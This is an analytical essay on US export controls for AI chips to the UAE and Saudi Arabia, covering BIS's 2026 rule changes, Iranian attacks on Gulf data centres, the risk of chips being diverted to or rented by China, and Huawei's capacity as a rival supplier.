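In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports related to chemical, biological and missile technology, and into A:5, the group for close allies. The UAE became the only member of A:5 that belongs to no multilateral export control regime, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Saudi Arabia and Israel stayed outside A:5.

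Membership of A:5 would normally have freed the whole country from the chip licence requirement, but BIS kept the requirement for most buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists those that can now receive AI chips without a licence: Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned companies do not qualify as government agencies. Other businesses can apply to join the list, and BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

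The list has no limit on the number of chips, so the companies that matter most to the Abu Dhabi campus can now import as many as Nvidia will sell them. For G42 and Core42, the approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts. They must become American companies by then or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. This would give Washington more authority over the company, but it would also reverse Miller's investment test, since American investors would be putting money into an Abu Dhabi company.

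BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. Just Security argues that Washington gave away its control over compute for very little, with no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. This is a strong objection, although its claim that G42 has "near-unfettered access" understates the importance of the expiry date, since Washington can still use the April deadline to demand conditions. It has less leverage over the eight American companies, whose approval has no expiry date.

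### War and the data centres

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated against the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Amazon's cloud servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July. The Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, released a video threatening the Stargate UAE campus. When a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

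Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made the data centres targets by treating them as a test of Gulf loyalty and then using them for its own military. If that is right, a safeguard in the 2025 deals has a serious drawback. American companies were to run most of the UAE's chips so that Washington could trust the sites, but having American companies run a site may also make it a more attractive target for Iran.

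The war may also weaken the argument about crowding out, the fear that Gulf subsidies would draw investors away from the United States. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months on average in the UAE, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. Some of the Just Security contributors modelled how the fighting might affect returns. They assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance costing 0.5% of the capital invested. Under these assumptions, which they consider fairly conservative, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Investors would then have a reason to build in America whatever the export rules allowed.

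Satellite images suggest that work on the Stargate campus is continuing, and Nvidia said in October 2026 that its plans in the region had not changed, according to Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*. Nvidia has chips to sell there, so its reassurance is weaker evidence than the satellite images. But Responsible Statecraft's *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve* (2026) warned in late November that an all-out Iranian attack on the Gulf's AI infrastructure could have catastrophic long-term economic effects.

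The three risks in Miller's article did not include military attack. He was listing the reasons that people in Washington had given, so the omission reflects their debate as much as his own judgement. He did discuss a physical danger in his February 2026 lecture, noting how badly an earthquake in Taiwan could damage the chip supply chain. A search for his views on the Iranian strikes or the UAE's new status found none. The published summary of his December 2026 podcast appearance, *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (The Long Game Podcast, 2026), covered Nvidia, the diversion of chips and export controls on China, but not the Gulf.

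## China as a hidden user of Gulf chips and as a rival supplier

Critics of the Gulf chip sales fear that Chinese companies will end up using the chips, a risk that depends on how well anyone polices Gulf data centres. Supporters fear that Huawei will equip the Gulf if the United States refuses to, but how much Huawei could supply depends on how many chips China can make and spare.

### Miller's evidence on diversion

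In his May 2025 article on Trump's tour, Miller wrote that the UAE had held air exercises with China in Xinjiang and that Saudi Arabia had reportedly asked to use Huawei equipment alongside American chips.

The exercises show that the UAE's relationship with China was military as well as commercial, but a country can train with Chinese pilots without giving Chinese companies its chips. The Saudi request is more relevant, because network equipment carries the data entering and leaving a data centre. Elizabeth Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, warns that China could gain access through hardware or software connected to American systems, or through a contractor or cloud customer, and that the Gulf partner might not know.

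Neither example shows that Gulf chips would end up serving China, and Miller thought this depended largely on whether American monitoring worked. He seems right, since Gulf governments want good relations with both the United States and China, and their promises are hard to check from outside. But in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025), he wrote that enforcement had been much less effective than most observers expected.

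One of Miller's examples was a shell company that worked with Huawei and illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC until 2024. Miller called it a larger source of chips for Huawei than all of China's domestic manufacturing. Two million is ten times the number of AI chips that US officials expected Huawei to make in 2025, though it is a cumulative total rather than one year's output. Huawei also had to pair the processors with high-bandwidth memory, most of which it bought or smuggled from abroad.

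The case shows that checks can fail on a huge scale even at TSMC, the company Washington has most reason to watch. A data centre that rents out computing power has the same difficulty, because it too must find out who is behind each customer. But the chips in this case came from Taiwan, a tier-one ally under the diffusion rule, so it is not evidence against the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

More recently, SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI (2026). That is more than seven times the capacity that the November 2025 licences for G42 and Humain would fill together. If the estimate is even roughly correct, China has obtained far more restricted chips by other routes than those licences allow the two Gulf companies.

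BIS, the agency responsible for stopping this, is small. Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, described it in 2025 as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped. But it keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. BIS acknowledged in its July 2026 Federal Register rule that illicit buyers might try to exploit the country's excellent transport links.

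### Smuggling and renting

Repeated inspections can detect smuggling, because smuggled chips are no longer in the data centre. Miller thought that smuggling millions of chips would be logistically very difficult. It would be especially difficult at the Abu Dhabi campus, where American companies are to run most of the machines and would notice if large numbers went missing.

A Chinese company can rent the chips without moving them, and until November 2026 this was mostly legal. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai therefore needed a licence to buy advanced chips but could rent the same chips without one, unless a condition of the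 data centre's own licence forbade it.

In the AI Frontiers article, Miller wrote that Chinese firms could try to access American cloud services illegally and that controls on this access might be "surprisingly leaky". But the law did not cover much of Chinese firms' access to these services, so better enforcement could not have stopped it.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with the rule that also formally rescinded the diffusion rule. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if a Chinese company is the customer's ultimate parent. Officials will decide applications case by case.

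The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This is about 760 H100s at the CSIS conversion rate, or roughly 200 of the GB300s that G42 and Humain have permission to buy. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech reportedly used in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to prevent evasion. The rule counts the computing power of linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. A data centre that receives chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

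The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries that BIS considers unusually likely to be used for diversion. American companies can still supply their own sites there without a licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, was part of the background to the rule. For these countries, the licence requirement addresses smuggling as well as renting, since officials can examine the buyer before any chips ship.

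According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. This suggests renting to Chinese customers was a substantial business, though delayed contracts may still go ahead if BIS grants licences.

### Whether the rule reaches the UAE

No Gulf state is on the list of five. Saudi Arabia already needed licences, and the UAE had received its more favourable status in July. The limits on Chinese remote use of Emirati data centres had been conditions of the export licences, so the new status removed them for companies that no longer needed licences, as Just Security pointed out in August.

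US officials had disagreed over G42's licences, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that there would no longer be room for that debate after the July change (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

The November rule appears to reach the UAE. It applies to data centres "wherever located", and BIS put the new control in part 744 of its regulations, which covers forbidden uses and users. Under the July rule, the UAE's approved companies remain subject to part 744. G42 can therefore import chips for its ordinary business without a licence, but it needs one to import a large number of them to rent to a Chinese company.

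Suppose a Chinese AI developer wants to rent 1,000 H100s from G42. Before July 2026, G42's licence conditions restricted such access. Between July and November, G42 no longer needed a licence, and no general ban on renting to Chinese companies had replaced those conditions. Since November 19, a seller that knows of the plan needs a licence before shipping the chips. If the chips are already in Abu Dhabi, G42 needs a licence before renting them to the developer.

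The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot ignore obvious warning signs. The November rule also requires data centres to check whether their customers have Chinese owners.

However, the rule did not bring back the security conditions on G42's earlier licences. Officials used to examine each large purchase in advance and could demand reports afterwards. For the approved Emirati companies, officials now rely mainly on sellers and data centres to recognise a forbidden customer and apply for a licence. The United States therefore has more direct control over chips in Saudi Arabia, where Humain still needs a licence and officials can attach conditions to it.

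Dent calls the November rule a major step forward but not a complete solution. She argues that Washington needs independent proof that Gulf companies can verify who owns their customers and whom those customers work for. G42 has publicly renounced its links to China, but Dent wants its operations, ownership, partnerships and access to technology verified. She thinks Saudi Arabia's case is getting harder to make because it still works with both American and Chinese technology companies. She sees the Gulf as a test of whether Washington can enforce the rule in other countries' data centres.

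The details of the rule support her concern. Its threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could in principle rent several hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train a large model, because chips must exchange data constantly during training, but it could work for running a finished model for customers.

BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This spares ordinary businesses, but it makes enforcement harder. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trains recommendation models and also develops chatbots. If it rented chips, the data centre's operator would have to find out which of these it was using them for, and what a user is doing with the chips is the hardest of Heim's three questions to answer.

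Washington does have ways to press the UAE. BIS has warned that it could downgrade the export status of any country that tolerates evasion, which would threaten the benefits the UAE gained in July. If G42 has not become an American company by April 6, 2027, it must also apply to keep its licence-free access, and officials could ask for customer records before they decide. That date is less than two months after the deadline for data centres with existing Chinese customers.

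### Whether Huawei could supply the Gulf

The case for selling chips to the Gulf despite these risks relies heavily on the idea that China would otherwise sell chips there. The Middle East Institute warns that by turning away from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the United States could create a vacuum that China "will be quick to fill". David Sacks assumes something similar when he claims that the deals box China out of the region.

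Miller's AI Frontiers article contains the best evidence in his work against the idea that China could be a rival supplier. He cited the US commerce secretary's testimony that Huawei would produce only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024, so Huawei could not come close to meeting demand at home. The only announced export deal Miller found was for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. He concluded that there was no serious Chinese alternative for AI infrastructure in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or elsewhere.

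Huawei's entire output would have covered 40% of the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year that the UAE expected to buy, and Huawei's chips were less capable. Even if Huawei had abandoned its Chinese customers, it could not have fully supplied the Abu Dhabi campus.

Miller attributed the shortage mainly to controls on chipmaking machinery. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would probably have received its first in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thought that with these machines SMIC would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. If he is right, how many chips China can export has little to do with whether the United States sells chips to Abu Dhabi.

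The evidence on how scarce chips are in China is mixed. DeepSeek restricted access to its API in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to serve its users. But Miller also cited media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be sitting unused. He suspected poor management by state-owned companies, some of which may have bought chips for political reasons. These reports complicate Miller's earlier point that a country short of compute can't export it, although idle chips in a badly run Chinese data centre aren't a supply that Huawei could ship to Riyadh.

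Miller's figures are less decisive for small orders. The November 2025 licences covered 70,000 chips for G42 and Humain together, about a third of the number Huawei was expected to make that year. Beijing might think a sale of that size worthwhile for political reasons, even if it left Chinese companies short and gave the buyers much less computing power than the licensed chips would. The buyers would also take a legal risk. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls and lead to fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A Gulf company that also wants Nvidia chips has good reason to avoid that risk.

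### The reply that restrictions create rivals

Supporters of exports have a stronger argument about the longer term. Nvidia and other American chip companies say that restrictions encourage China to develop better technology and then sell it worldwide. The American Security Project argues that Beijing responded to the controls by improving domestic chipmaking and building its own AI industry, and that broad controls ceded influence over AI in the Middle East to China.

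The first part of this is plausible. Miller reports that most estimates show Chinese production growing over the next few years, though he was unsure how quickly and expected TSMC to expand as well. The second part is harder to reconcile with his evidence, at least for chips. China may have gained influence through other products, such as surveillance and city-management systems, which do not require Huawei to equip a gigawatt data centre.

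China was already trying to build its own chip industry before Washington stepped up its controls in 2018, and the limits on its own access to machinery and chips gave it a further reason. Refusing a licence to Humain would instead add a possible customer for Huawei, but Huawei already had more demand at home than it could meet. The refusal would help Huawei more once it has chips to spare, so this argument against restricting Gulf sales becomes stronger as Chinese output grows.

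By February 2026 the Middle East Institute (2026) believed this was happening. It said China's AI industry was gaining ground through the volume of its chips and their aggressive deployment abroad, and that the Gulf states could achieve their ambitions by working with Beijing, though this would take longer and be more complicated. A search found no figures for Huawei's output and exports in 2026 that would confirm this or show how outdated Miller's estimate is. His numbers are good evidence that the Gulf had no comparable Chinese offer when Trump made the deals, but weaker evidence about the choice Washington faces now.

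American chip sales to China could also affect the answer. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more capable successor to the H100. According to a summary by WWSG (2025), Miller responded in the *Washington Post* that a growing share of the American AI industry saw unrestricted chip sales to China as a threat to its business as well as to national security. He described the underlying choice as whether to control chipmaking tools, chips or cloud services, with each option helping some American companies and hurting others.

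In January 2026, under a rule in the Federal Register, BIS began to consider H200 exports to China case by case, with conditions on American supply, the buyer's security and independent testing. If many of these sales go through, Chinese companies will have less need to rent similar chips in the Gulf, though they will still want the newer Blackwell chips. The sales could also ease the chip shortage in China that has kept Huawei from exporting. The United States would then be helping to create the Chinese competition that it cites as a reason to sell chips to the Gulf.
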